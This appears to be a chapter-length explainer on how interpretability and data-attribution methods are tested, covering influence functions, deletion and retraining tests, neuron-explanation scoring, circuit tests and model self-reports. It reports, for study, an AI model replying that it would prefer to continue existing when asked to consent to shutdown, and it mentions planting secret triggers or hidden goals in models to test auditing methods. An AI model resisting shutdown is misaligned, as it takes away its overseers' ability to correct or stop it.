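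The formula assumes that training found the unique best parameters. This assumption is reasonable for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and Koh and Liang's estimates for one closely matched the results of actual retraining for the 500 most influential of 55,000 images. Large neural networks usually have no unique best parameters, and developers stop training before it fully converges. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews studies that found discrepancies between estimates and retraining in such networks. Practical versions of the formula replace H with an approximation that always has an inverse, which makes the calculation possible but does not remove the discrepancies.

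### Top documents for a large language model

Until 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than about 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to a model with 52 billion, using a faster approximation of the inverse Hessian called EK-FAC. They also printed the training passages ranked most influential for individual outputs.

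In the best-known example from "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions", a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For the largest model, the training passage with the highest estimated influence on this reply came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Another highly ranked passage described a man close to death in a desert. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages were about Anglican bishops and a coalition government, and mainly shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply.

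It is tempting to conclude that the assistant resisted shutdown because of the story about Hal. Grosse and colleagues gave several reasons for caution:

- The assistant that wrote the reply was a larger, fine-tuned model. They analysed smaller models before fine-tuning, so the passages may help explain how such a reply became possible, but not why the assistant chose it.
- They searched only a fraction of the training data and probably missed more influential passages.
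- They considered only the parameters in the MLP layers.
- Influence functions match the effect of retraining poorly in neural networks. They are better understood as estimating a small adjustment to the finished model.

They also left out passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because such passages often looked irrelevant. They didn't know whether these influences were real or errors. This is a selection effect, since the rule tends to remove passages that would have made the method look worse. An appendix summarizes the full lists for several outputs, including the passages they left out.

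Judging by the scores, no single passage seems to have mattered much. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by e, or about 2.7. None of the passages for the eight plotted outputs scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1. In another example, where the assistant refuses to trade harmlessness for helpfulness, the largest model's top passage was about designing goals for AI systems. It scored 0.126, so another copy would make the reply about 13% more probable. That is a small change for a reply of about a hundred words, which has a tiny probability to begin with.

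The smaller model's top passage for the same reply scored 0.681, enough to almost double the probability. The passage was about parody and misinformation, but it shared the phrase "race to the bottom" with the reply. So a passage with a theme very similar to the reply's can have a smaller estimated effect than one that shares a few words with it.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that the outputs they studied drew on many training examples. In one model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, but that 1% was still tens of thousands of passages out of millions.

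### Fifty pages with the same date

If many pages contain the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing. Suppose 50 pages give 1871 as the year the lighthouse opened, and each independently has a 20% chance of being enough for the model to learn the year. With n of these pages in the training data, the model learns it with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Pages in the training data | Probability that the model knows the date |
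|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9986% |
| 49 | 99.9982% |
| 25 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0 | 0% |

This is overdetermination in the training data. Removing one page lowers the probability by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Fifty such effects add up to less than 0.02 points, but removing all 50 pages lowers the probability by almost 100 points. The model gives the date because of the 50 pages together, not because of page 17 or any other single page. Matlin and colleagues note that, in general, the sum of documents' scores need not equal the effect of the group.

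A researcher can test the pages' combined effect by removing every page that contains the date from the training data, but she has to find them all. If she removes 45 and misses five, the model still has a 67% chance of giving the correct date.

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score measures how well attribution scores predict what happens when a researcher trains on different parts of the data. The procedure for one output is:

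1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for example half of it each time.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record how strongly it favours the output.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. This sum is the prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by actual result, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

Researchers then average the correlation over many outputs. A score of 1 means that the predictions put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means that the predicted order had no correlation with the actual order.

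Suppose there are four training pages, A, B, C and D, and an attribution method gives them scores of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Pages A and B both contain the lighthouse's date. The four pages form six possible pairs. The probabilities in the third column are invented.

| Training pages | Predicted sum | Actual probability of "1871" | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 12 | 90% | 1 | 3 |
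| A, C | 10 | 92% | 2 | 1 |
| A, D | 9 | 88% | 3 | 4 |
| B, C | 6 | 91% | 4 | 2 |
| B, D | 5 | 87% | 5 | 5 |
| C, D | 3 | 30% | 6 | 6 |

The rank differences are 2, 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 10. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 10 / (6 × 35) = 0.71. The method correctly predicts that the model does worst without A and B. It also wrongly predicts that having both is much better than having one, when either is enough.

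Training on random halves of the data reveals little about the source of a fact that appears on 50 pages. A typical half contains about 25 of those pages, which in the earlier example still gives the model a 99.6% chance of getting the date right. The chance that a half contains none of them is roughly one in a quadrillion, so the test would almost never include a model trained without those pages, which is the case that would show where the fact came from.

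Scores on real models are far from perfect. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) introduced an influence method that needs fewer computing resources and tested it on GPT-2 small, where its best version scored 0.34. EK-FAC scored 0.39 but took 20 hours to process a batch of queries that LoRIF processed in under five minutes. A method that ranked training examples by how similar the model's internal activity on them was to its activity on the query scored 0.01.

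Li and colleagues also tested the claim about single examples directly. They picked 50 of 1,024 training sequences at random and retrained GPT-2 small without each one. Because training is partly random, they repeated this with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. The average rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.40, so the estimates were informative but often ranked examples in the wrong order. Agreement would probably be lower with only one trained model, because Li and colleagues averaged both the estimates and the effects over all 50 seeds. They also chose the sequences at random, so the result may not apply to the top-ranked ones that people usually show.

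### Removing the top documents and retraining

Removing the top-ranked examples together comes closer to testing what a reader of such a list cares about. For each of ten passages, Li and colleagues removed 128 of about 230,000 training sequences. Removing the top-ranked 128 raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a passage, by 0.87 on average, while removing the bottom-ranked 128 lowered it by 0.07. The top sequences as a group therefore helped the model predict those passages, although ten is a small sample.

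Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tested attribution on planted errors. They fine-tuned models on short factual questions and consistently swapped some of the answers, for instance replacing "Italy" with "Canada" in half of the examples where Italy was the answer. They then collected new questions to which a model gave the swapped answer in all five attempts. For each swapped answer, they removed the ten examples that an attribution method ranked highest, retrained, and counted how often the error remained.

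| Method for choosing the ten examples | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Similar internal activity | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS, a gradient method for choosing fine-tuning data | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |

The sizes of the datasets imply that each swap appeared in about 60 examples on average, so about 50 remained after the removal. The ten examples each method picked may have been unusually important and responsible for most of the errors. But the errors may also have become rarer because Jiao and colleagues had chosen questions that the original model got wrong every time, and a retrained model might do better on them whichever examples were missing. The comparison doesn't include removing ten random examples, which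 would have shown how much of the drop to expect anyway.

The differences between methods are more informative, because all of them were tested on the same questions. Cosine similarity between gradients did much better than keyword search on both Llama models. The gradient dot product did slightly worse than keyword search on both, so a method that uses gradients won't necessarily find causes.

In another test by Jiao and colleagues, keyword search was better than LESS at finding supporting documents but worse at finding influential ones. Each fact had ten supporting examples in the training data. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, keyword search found 87% of them in its top 50 results, and LESS found only 4%. But after retraining without a method's top ten examples, the model still got 39% of the facts right when keyword search had chosen them, and 29% when LESS had. The examples LESS chose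 apparently mattered more to the answers, even though few of them contained the facts. They may have helped the model answer such questions in general.

### What redundancy and distractors do to the rankings

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues measured how redundancy affects attribution when the correct source documents are known. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as the value that a function with a made-up name always returns. The model could have learned these facts only from the fine-tuning documents. For a fact that appeared in N documents, they measured what share of those documents an attribution method ranked in its top N.

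A method called TRAK found about 90% of the relevant documents when there was one per fact, but fewer than 10% when there were 50. The share EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45% with the same change. Yu and colleagues then added distractors, documents in the same format as the test question but about an irrelevant function. With these added, TRAK found almost none of the relevant documents, and EK-FAC found fewer than before. Keyword search did well throughout because the invented function names were easy to match.

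One proposed cause of these failures is the way attribution methods combine scores. The evidence for a fact is often in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document dilutes it. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model assigns probability p to a token, the gradient of the usual loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of an alternative based on log-odds. For a token predicted with 99% confidence, the usual gradient is therefore a hundredth of the log-odds gradient, even if that token contains the fact.

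In one test with 50 documents per fact, plus distractors, switching to the log-odds loss and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of the right documents that a simple gradient method found from 1% to 100%. Either change alone raised it to only 30–35%. The log-odds loss also helped on an existing set of real facts. When the researchers removed TRAK's top-ranked documents and retrained, accuracy fell by 40% with the log-odds loss, compared with 8% with the old one.

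The number of tokens to count is another setting, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that outside such experiments there is no known answer to tune it against. A method also scores higher on their measure for finding all 50 documents, which is appropriate for a claim about the group but doesn't show that removing any one document would have changed the answer.

### When changing the weights has little effect

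Influence functions are meant to predict how a model's behaviour would change if a training example counted for more or less. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that these predictions can match the results of real interventions only weakly. They studied how often four language models declined to answer unanswerable questions. For each model, they identified the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to encourage this behaviour most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most. One example in the first group was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a reply declining to give it.

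They then doubled the weight of these examples or deleted them, and retrained the model. The effects were unstable, were not reliably larger than those of making the same changes to random examples, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Trying other weights didn't produce the predicted pattern either.

Rewriting the replies worked much better. When Luo and colleagues replaced the replies in the selected examples with refusals, the models declined to answer more often, and when they replaced them with direct answers, the models declined less often. Both effects were larger than when they rewrote random examples, so the influence scores did identify useful examples to change. But a rewritten example trains the model on a different reply, so its effect doesn't show that the original example caused the original behaviour. Luo and colleagues also point out that rewriting doesn't test what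 the influence function predicts.

Ranking whole documents may be part of the problem. Matlin and colleagues describe work by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who tried to make a small model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores for toxic outputs reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The high scores came from toxic passages, but also from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Penalising particular tokens during training instead reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

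### Judging the top document for 1,000 queries

Li and colleagues also measured how often LoRIF's top-ranked fine-tuning example is relevant to the query, using OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B. They sampled 1,000 prompts for each model, had the model respond, and retrieved the top-ranked example for each response. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated each example's relevance from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical).

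| Rating of LoRIF's top example | OLMo-3-7B | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, completely irrelevant | 17.8% | 16.0% |
| 2, vaguely related | 17.7% | 25.7% |
| 3, same broad topic | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| 4, closely related | 19.9% | 18.2% |
| 5, nearly identical | 19.2% | 15.1% |

For OLMo, someone hand-picking a few examples could have chosen them from almost 200 nearly identical pairs or from almost as many irrelevant ones. LoGRA, an earlier method, did worse. Its top example was completely irrelevant for 31.7% of the OLMo queries and 41.3% of the Apertus queries.

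Relevance ratings still measure a kind of resemblance, and Li and colleagues say that they don't replace causal tests. They therefore also trained OLMo for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of its response rose. Examples chosen for similar internal activity were more relevant on average than LoGRA's (2.83 against 2.49) but raised the probability much less (0.14% against 0.55%). LoRIF's examples scored highest on both measures (3.04 and 0.99%). This test measures the effect of seeing an example again, so it can't show what would have happened if the model had never seen it. Matlin and colleagues note that an example may have helped a model learn something but add little once the model has learned it.

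Li and colleagues also looked for fine-tuning examples that both LoRIF and LoGRA ranked first for many queries but that a similarity search did not retrieve. They describe one in detail, a request for a discriminatory monologue, framed as fiction, with a reply that added a disclaimer and then complied. It ranked first for queries about verbal abuse, consumer protection law and other sensitive subjects. They suggest that the model may have learned from it to add a disclaimer and comply.

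The example may also rank high because the model predicts it badly. Koh and Liang showed that such examples tend to have more influence in general, so an unusual example could come first for many queries without teaching a specific habit. Li and colleagues suggest replacing such replies with safer ones and retesting the model on the same kinds of queries. Doing the same with a few equally unusual examples on other subjects would help show whether the original example taught the habit or ranks high only because it is unusual.

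## Testing explanations by predicting what the model will do

A ranking of training examples is worth more if it correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes those examples and retrains the model. The same standard applies to heatmaps, feature labels and circuits. Correct predictions support an explanation when they are about cases that weren't used to find it.

Suppose a researcher reads ten passages that strongly activate a feature, sees that all ten mention ferries, and labels the feature "ferries". The ten passages are not evidence for the label, because she wrote it to fit them. She then takes 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and uses the label to predict which ones do. If she gets 90 right, when guessing would get about 50, the label has passed a held-out test, which uses only cases that played no part in finding or tuning the explanation.

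### Discovery cases and test cases

Researchers usually divide their cases into a training set and a test set before they start. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), for example, trains a probe for grammatical sentences on 1,600 sentences drawn at random from a set of 2,000 and tests it on the other 400. A harder version trains the probe on sentences about one grammatical rule and tests it on sentences about another, such as verb agreement. Success on the 400 sentences shows that the probe works on more sentences of the same kind. If it also works on another rule, that suggests it has found something about grammaticality in general.

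The division fails if information about the test cases reaches the person or program that writes the explanation. The most obvious way this happens is that some examples are used both to write the explanation and to test it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined delphi, a public program that labels features and scores the labels. Delphi draws both sets of examples with the same random seed, so for every feature, the model that wrote the label had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples.

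Using the test cases repeatedly also leaks information. If a researcher tries 20 useless labels on the same 100 passages, the best will typically get about 59 right by luck. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, guarded against this with three sets of questions. They used 97 questions to make design choices, tested once on another 105, and drew 500 new ones after fixing their method. They still report a leak, because they picked one of their models by comparing candidates on the 105 test questions. They therefore regard that model's results on the other sets as cleaner.

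A researcher's hopes can affect the test too, if the person who found a pattern also decides whether it holds. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) gives these two jobs to separate AI agents. The first proposes hypotheses about a model's behaviour. The second, which has no record of the first one's work, is told to try to refute each hypothesis and tests it on 100 new queries.

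### Deleting the parts that are supposed to matter

A heatmap implies a prediction, which is that deleting the highlighted parts will change the output more than deleting other parts. A removal test checks this:

1. Rank the input's features by their scores.
2. Delete the top few, for instance by cutting words or painting pixels grey.
3. Run the model on what remains and record how much the output changed.
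4. Delete the same number of features at random, many times, and compare.

A model might score film reviews by adding up points for words: −1 for "slow", 0 for "start", +4 for "superb" and +1 for "acting". The review "Slow start, superb acting" would score 4. An explanation that names two of these four words could name any of six pairs.

| Deleted words | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| superb, acting | −1 | 5 |
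| start, superb | 0 | 4 |
| slow, superb | 1 | 3 |
| start, acting | 3 | 1 |
| slow, acting | 4 | 0 |
| slow, start | 5 | −1 |

The average drop is 2, so an explanation that lists "superb" and "acting" does much better than chance. But one that lists "superb" and "slow" also beats the average, although "slow" counted against the review. Random deletion is easy to beat, especially when most of the input is irrelevant. *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification* (2025), a study of handwriting, deletes only black pixels in its test. Otherwise random deletion would mostly remove blank paper, and almost any heatmap would beat it.

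A researcher can also keep the highlighted words and delete everything else, to see whether they are enough alone. This can reverse the result. Suppose another model gives a review a 70% probability of being positive if it contains "superb", "excellent" or both, 90% if it also contains "recommend", and 30% if it contains only "recommend". A review contains all three words, and two explanations each name one of them.

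| Word named | Probability without the word | Drop | Probability with only the word | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 90% | 0 points | 70% | 20 points |
| recommend | 70% | 20 points | 30% | 60 points |

A large drop is good in the first test and bad in the second, so "recommend" does better in the first and "superb" does better in the second. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these two measures can disagree like this, and that each can also disagree with a third. The third measure treats an explanation's scores as numerical predictions. If "superb" has a score of 4, deleting the word should lower the output by 4. The measure averages the squared errors of these predictions over many such changes.

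Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people have to justify their choice of measure by how they will use the explanation. The first test matters to someone who wants to know which word to cut from the review, and the second to someone who wants to know whether a stated reason was sufficient.

The result also depends on what replaces the deleted parts. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 heatmap methods, using over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement. This happens even in a linear model. Suppose the output is a + 3b, with a = 10 and b = 1. Replacing a with zero lowers the output by 10, and replacing b with zero lowers it by 3, so a method that ranks a first scores higher. If the test instead adds the same small amount of noise to either feature, the output changes three times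 as much when the noise is in b, so a method that ranks b first scores higher.

### Unnatural inputs and retraining

A photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the model's training data. If the model then gets the label wrong, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar holes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of the holes in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network labelled 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A new network trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels missing got 63.53% right. Most of the information was still there, and the original network failed because it had never learned to handle missing pixels.

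Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed retraining after removal, a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It applies a heatmap method to every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with an average colour, trains new networks from scratch on the altered images and measures their accuracy. Lower accuracy means the method was better at finding informative pixels. They repeated this for 18 methods, three collections of photographs and several amounts of removal, training five networks each time.

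The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two variants of SmoothGrad, did far better than random, but SmoothGrad itself did not.

Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on artificial data in which only four of 16 features carried information. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted the useless features, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they had deleted all 12 useless features.

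Retraining produces a different network from the one being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that accuracy after retraining reflects which features matter in the dataset more than which ones matter to a particular model. Also, if two features carry the same information, deleting one doesn't change the accuracy, because the new network learns to use the other. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They suggest deleting different amounts and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy when the last copy of the information disappears.

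A more damaging objection is that a heatmap can score better after losing information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of deleting half of each bird photograph without consulting any network. Networks retrained on photographs with randomly scattered pixels deleted got 71% right, while those retrained on photographs with one random rectangle deleted got 28% right. A rectangle can hide most of a bird, but scattered gaps leave its shape visible. Because the test treats a larger drop in accuracy as the sign of a better explanation, it ranks the rectangle higher.

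Blurring a heatmap makes its highlighted areas more like blocks. When Song and colleagues blurred many heatmaps, the score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the network. A variant called ROAD had the same fault in 78 of 81 comparisons. ROAD avoids 99% of the computation needed for retraining, according to *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023).

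Song and colleagues also give a counterexample with two features, slightly adapted here. The first feature always equals the correct label, and the second is set by a coin toss. A faulty model relies on the second feature, so a correct explanation highlights it. But a model retrained without that feature can still predict every label from the first, so the explanation gets the worst possible score. A rule that highlights the first feature for every model gets the best possible score.

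The tests often disagree with one another as well. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, finds that ROAR, ROAD and two tests without retraining usually rank heatmap methods differently. Retraining also gives only one accuracy figure per method for a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether the heatmap in a particular case study is right. Deleting parts of that one image can test its heatmap, but the result has the ambiguity that retraining was meant to remove.

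### Predicting activity from a written explanation

Removal tests don't work on an explanation such as "this neuron responds to cold weather", which ranks no parts of an input. In simulation scoring, a person or model reads the explanation, predicts the neuron's activity on new text, and gets a score for how well the predictions match. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the method for language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It has three steps:

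1. GPT-4 reads passages along with the neuron's activity at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some new passages, and predicts the activity at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

Suppose the explanation is "cold weather" and the new text is "the blizzard closed schools". The predicted responses for the four words are 0, 10, 0 and 0, and the actual responses are 0, 8, 0 and 2. The correlation is 0.97, although the explanation doesn't account for the slight response to "schools".

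OpenAI scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 explanations, about a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. OpenAI published every score, so readers can also see the explanations that scored poorly.

OpenAI also warned that a high-scoring explanation might do very badly on unusual text, since it only describes a correlation. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the OpenAI team compared its scores with a more resource-intensive test that changed neurons' activity, and found them a reasonable substitute. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They took each explanation to mean that the neuron is active on all text about a concept and on no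 other text. By this standard, even the explanations in which GPT-4 had most confidence had high error rates. When they intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence that the neurons carried the concept to the model's output.

Simulation scoring is still used, for example in *NeuronScope* (2026), and related methods have become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Some newer tests use a yes-or-no judgement instead of a number. One is fuzzing, the test with marked words that Heap and colleagues used to compare trained and random networks.

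Scores that are easy to compute are not necessarily reliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Rewording an explanation barely affected its simulation score. But when they drew a new random set of example passages, almost none of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between features. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores stayed fairly steady throughout, so someone who looked only at averages would not have noticed that the rankings changed.

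Chen found that some test sets can be answered without reading the explanations. In one large public collection of fuzzing tests, 91% of the passages that activate a feature have the strongest activity exactly in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was right about 98% of the time, counting active and inactive passages equally. The collection doesn't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code. The language models that did the scoring were right 84% of the time. Only a few passages could show whether the models used the same shortcut, and there was no sign of it in those. Even so, a score of 84% is weak evidence for an explanation, because a rule that ignores explanations scores higher.

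A better comparison gives the scoring model a different feature's explanation. On passages that Chen cut at random points, one commercial model reached an average correlation of 0.33 with the right explanations and 0.01 with shuffled ones. The explanations therefore carried information about when the features were active, though a correlation of 0.33 leaves most of the variation in activity unexplained.

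### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Calling part of a model a circuit is a stronger claim than labelling a feature, because a circuit is supposed to contain the parts that carry out a behaviour. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) describes three statistical tests of this claim. If the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, it should be as likely to do better than the model on a random prompt as to do worse. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the behaviour, the model's performance without it should be unrelated to the whole model's performance. If every connection in the circuit is necessary, removing any one should do more damage than removing a connection that the researchers added at random.

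The tests covered two circuits that programmers had built into small models by hand and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. Of the four discovered circuits, the induction circuit continues repeated sequences. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The fourth circuit identifies the indirect object of a sentence.

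| Circuit | Behaves like the whole model | Nothing relevant outside it | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The hand-built circuits show that a correct circuit can pass. But passing either of the first two tests means only that the researchers detected no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. The first test also counts how often the circuit does worse than the model, regardless of how much worse. A circuit that is far worse on half of the prompts and slightly better on the other half therefore passes, while one that is slightly worse on every prompt fails.

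A circuit can fail these strict tests and still have some value, so Shi and colleagues also compared the four discovered circuits with random ones. The circuits for indirect objects and greater-than reproduced the model's behaviour better than most random circuits containing 90% of the model. This is less surprising than it sounds, because leaving out a random tenth of a model often breaks something the task needs, but it does show that these two circuits are not arbitrary collections of parts. However, the researchers could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, with little effect.

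A large effect from removing a circuit doesn't prove that the circuit contains everything important. For these same two circuits, replacing the whole model's activity with activity from an altered prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activity.

Shi and colleagues drew their test prompts from the same narrow tasks that others had used to find the circuits. Later researchers have used other kinds of prompts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did in their transfer tests, and have made comparisons with null models.

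### Asking a model what influenced its answer

Language models can also generate explanations of their own answers. If a user writes "I think the answer is Bach, but I'm not sure" and the model answers "Bach", it could also report whether it relied on the suggestion. Zhou and colleagues tested such reports in October 2026. They instructed models to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". Then they removed the suggestion and asked the same question four more times.

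They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer originally but at most once in the four reruns without the suggestion. They counted it as not influential if the model originally gave a different answer, or if it gave the suggested one in at least three of the reruns. They left out the cases in between. This is the but-for test again, so a suggestion that only reinforced an answer the model would have given anyway counts as not influential.

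Most suggestions don't change the model's answer, so accuracy alone is misleading. In one of the training experiments, the suggestion did not influence about 79% of the sampled answers. A model that always wrote "none" would therefore be right about 79% of the time without ever revealing an influence. Any accuracy figure needs to be compared with this base rate, the share of answers that were not influenced.

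Balanced accuracy corrects for the base rate by giving the two kinds of case equal weight:

½ × (share of influential cases the model reports + share of non-influential cases where it reports nothing).

Suppose that 210 of 1,000 answers were influenced and 790 were not. A model that always writes "none" has a plain accuracy of 79%, but its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5, the same as guessing. Another model reports 70% of the influences and correctly writes "none" in 80% of the other cases. It is right 147 + 632 = 779 times, so its plain accuracy is slightly lower, at 77.9%, but its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.7 + 0.8) = 0.75.

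The training experiment had the same problem. Zhou and colleagues rewarded a model for each correct statement. Writing "none" already earned most of the reward, so the model hardly learned to report influence, and its balanced accuracy on new questions was 0.51.

They also tested eleven leading commercial models on 1,708 questions, each with a right and a wrong suggestion. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66.

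| Model | Reports the suggestion when it was influential | Reports it when it was not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most of the models almost always write "none". GPT-5 mini reports most influences, but it reports a suggestion nearly as often when the suggestion made no difference.

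Training on the results of removal tests helped. Zhou and colleagues took a small open model's own answers, replaced only the final line with one that matched the test result, and trained the model on them. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy on test questions rose from 0.49 to 0.86. But a rule that reports the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model and questions. Among answers that agree with the suggestion, this rule always gives the same report, so it is useless there. The trained model scored 0.77 on those answers, so it had learned to do more than notice agreement.

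The improvement was partly limited to the kinds of information in the training data. A version trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of search results, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

### A good average and a wrong case

A method can do well on average and still be wrong about the case chosen as an example. GPT-5.5 had the best balanced accuracy of the commercial models, but a suggestion influenced only 270 of its roughly 3,400 answers. It reported the influence in about 150 of those, and falsely reported one in around 700 (23%) of the other answers. Its reports of relying on a suggestion are therefore correct less than one time in five.

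Choosing cases because they are interesting widens the gap. Suppose an explanation method is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Suppose also that 5% of the correct explanations are surprising, and that half of the wrong ones are, because errors tend to look odd. That gives 45 surprising explanations that are correct and 50 that are wrong. If a researcher shows only surprising explanations, more than half of them will be wrong, even though the method is 90% accurate.

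A reader of a case study wants to know how likely that particular explanation is to be wrong. The best way to find out is to test the case directly, when possible. If readers can remove a suggestion and rerun the question, they don't need to trust the model's statement about the suggestion. Four reruns still leave some doubt. If the model would give the suggested answer half of the time without the suggestion, there is a 31% chance that the suggestion will be labeled influential after four reruns, a 31% chance that it will be labeled not influential, and a 38% chance that the case will be left unscored. For heatmaps, the result of a direct test also depends on the measure used, as it did for "superb" and "recommend".

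Repeating the explanation with other seeds or example passages takes less work than testing its predictions. If the explanation changes a lot, at least some of the versions are wrong or incomplete. But agreement doesn't show that they are right, since an edge detector also draws the same outline of an image every time, without using the model.

A third approach is to estimate the error rate from similar cases whose answers are known. Zhou and colleagues examined answers from their trained model that agreed with a suggestion but had not been influenced by it. The model falsely reported an influence 16% of the time when all four reruns had given the same answer, and 40% of the time when only three had. Someone who knew which group a case belonged to could estimate its chance of error much more accurately than by using the overall error rate, which was also 16%.

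The 40% is still a rate for a group, and because it comes from 89 cases, the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 51%. Restricting the group to questions on the same subject would make it more like the case being explained but leave fewer cases to count. Applying the rate to one case also assumes that the case resembles a random member of its group, which is doubtful if somebody picked it because the explanation was striking.

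## Testing explanation methods on planted faults and with people

To measure how often an explanation method is right, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. They can create these by planting a fault, which means training a model to use a shortcut, respond to a secret trigger or pursue a hidden goal. They then give the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is. If the method leads the investigators to the fault, that is stronger evidence that the method works than a good score on a deletion test, which depends on the measure chosen and on what replaces the deleted parts.

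### The husky and the wolf

The best-known planted fault is in a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. People often retell this as a discovery about a real system. For example, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* as showing that Google's Inception network relied on snow to identify wolves.

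In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They used Inception only to turn the photographs into numbers, then trained a simple classifier on those numbers. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

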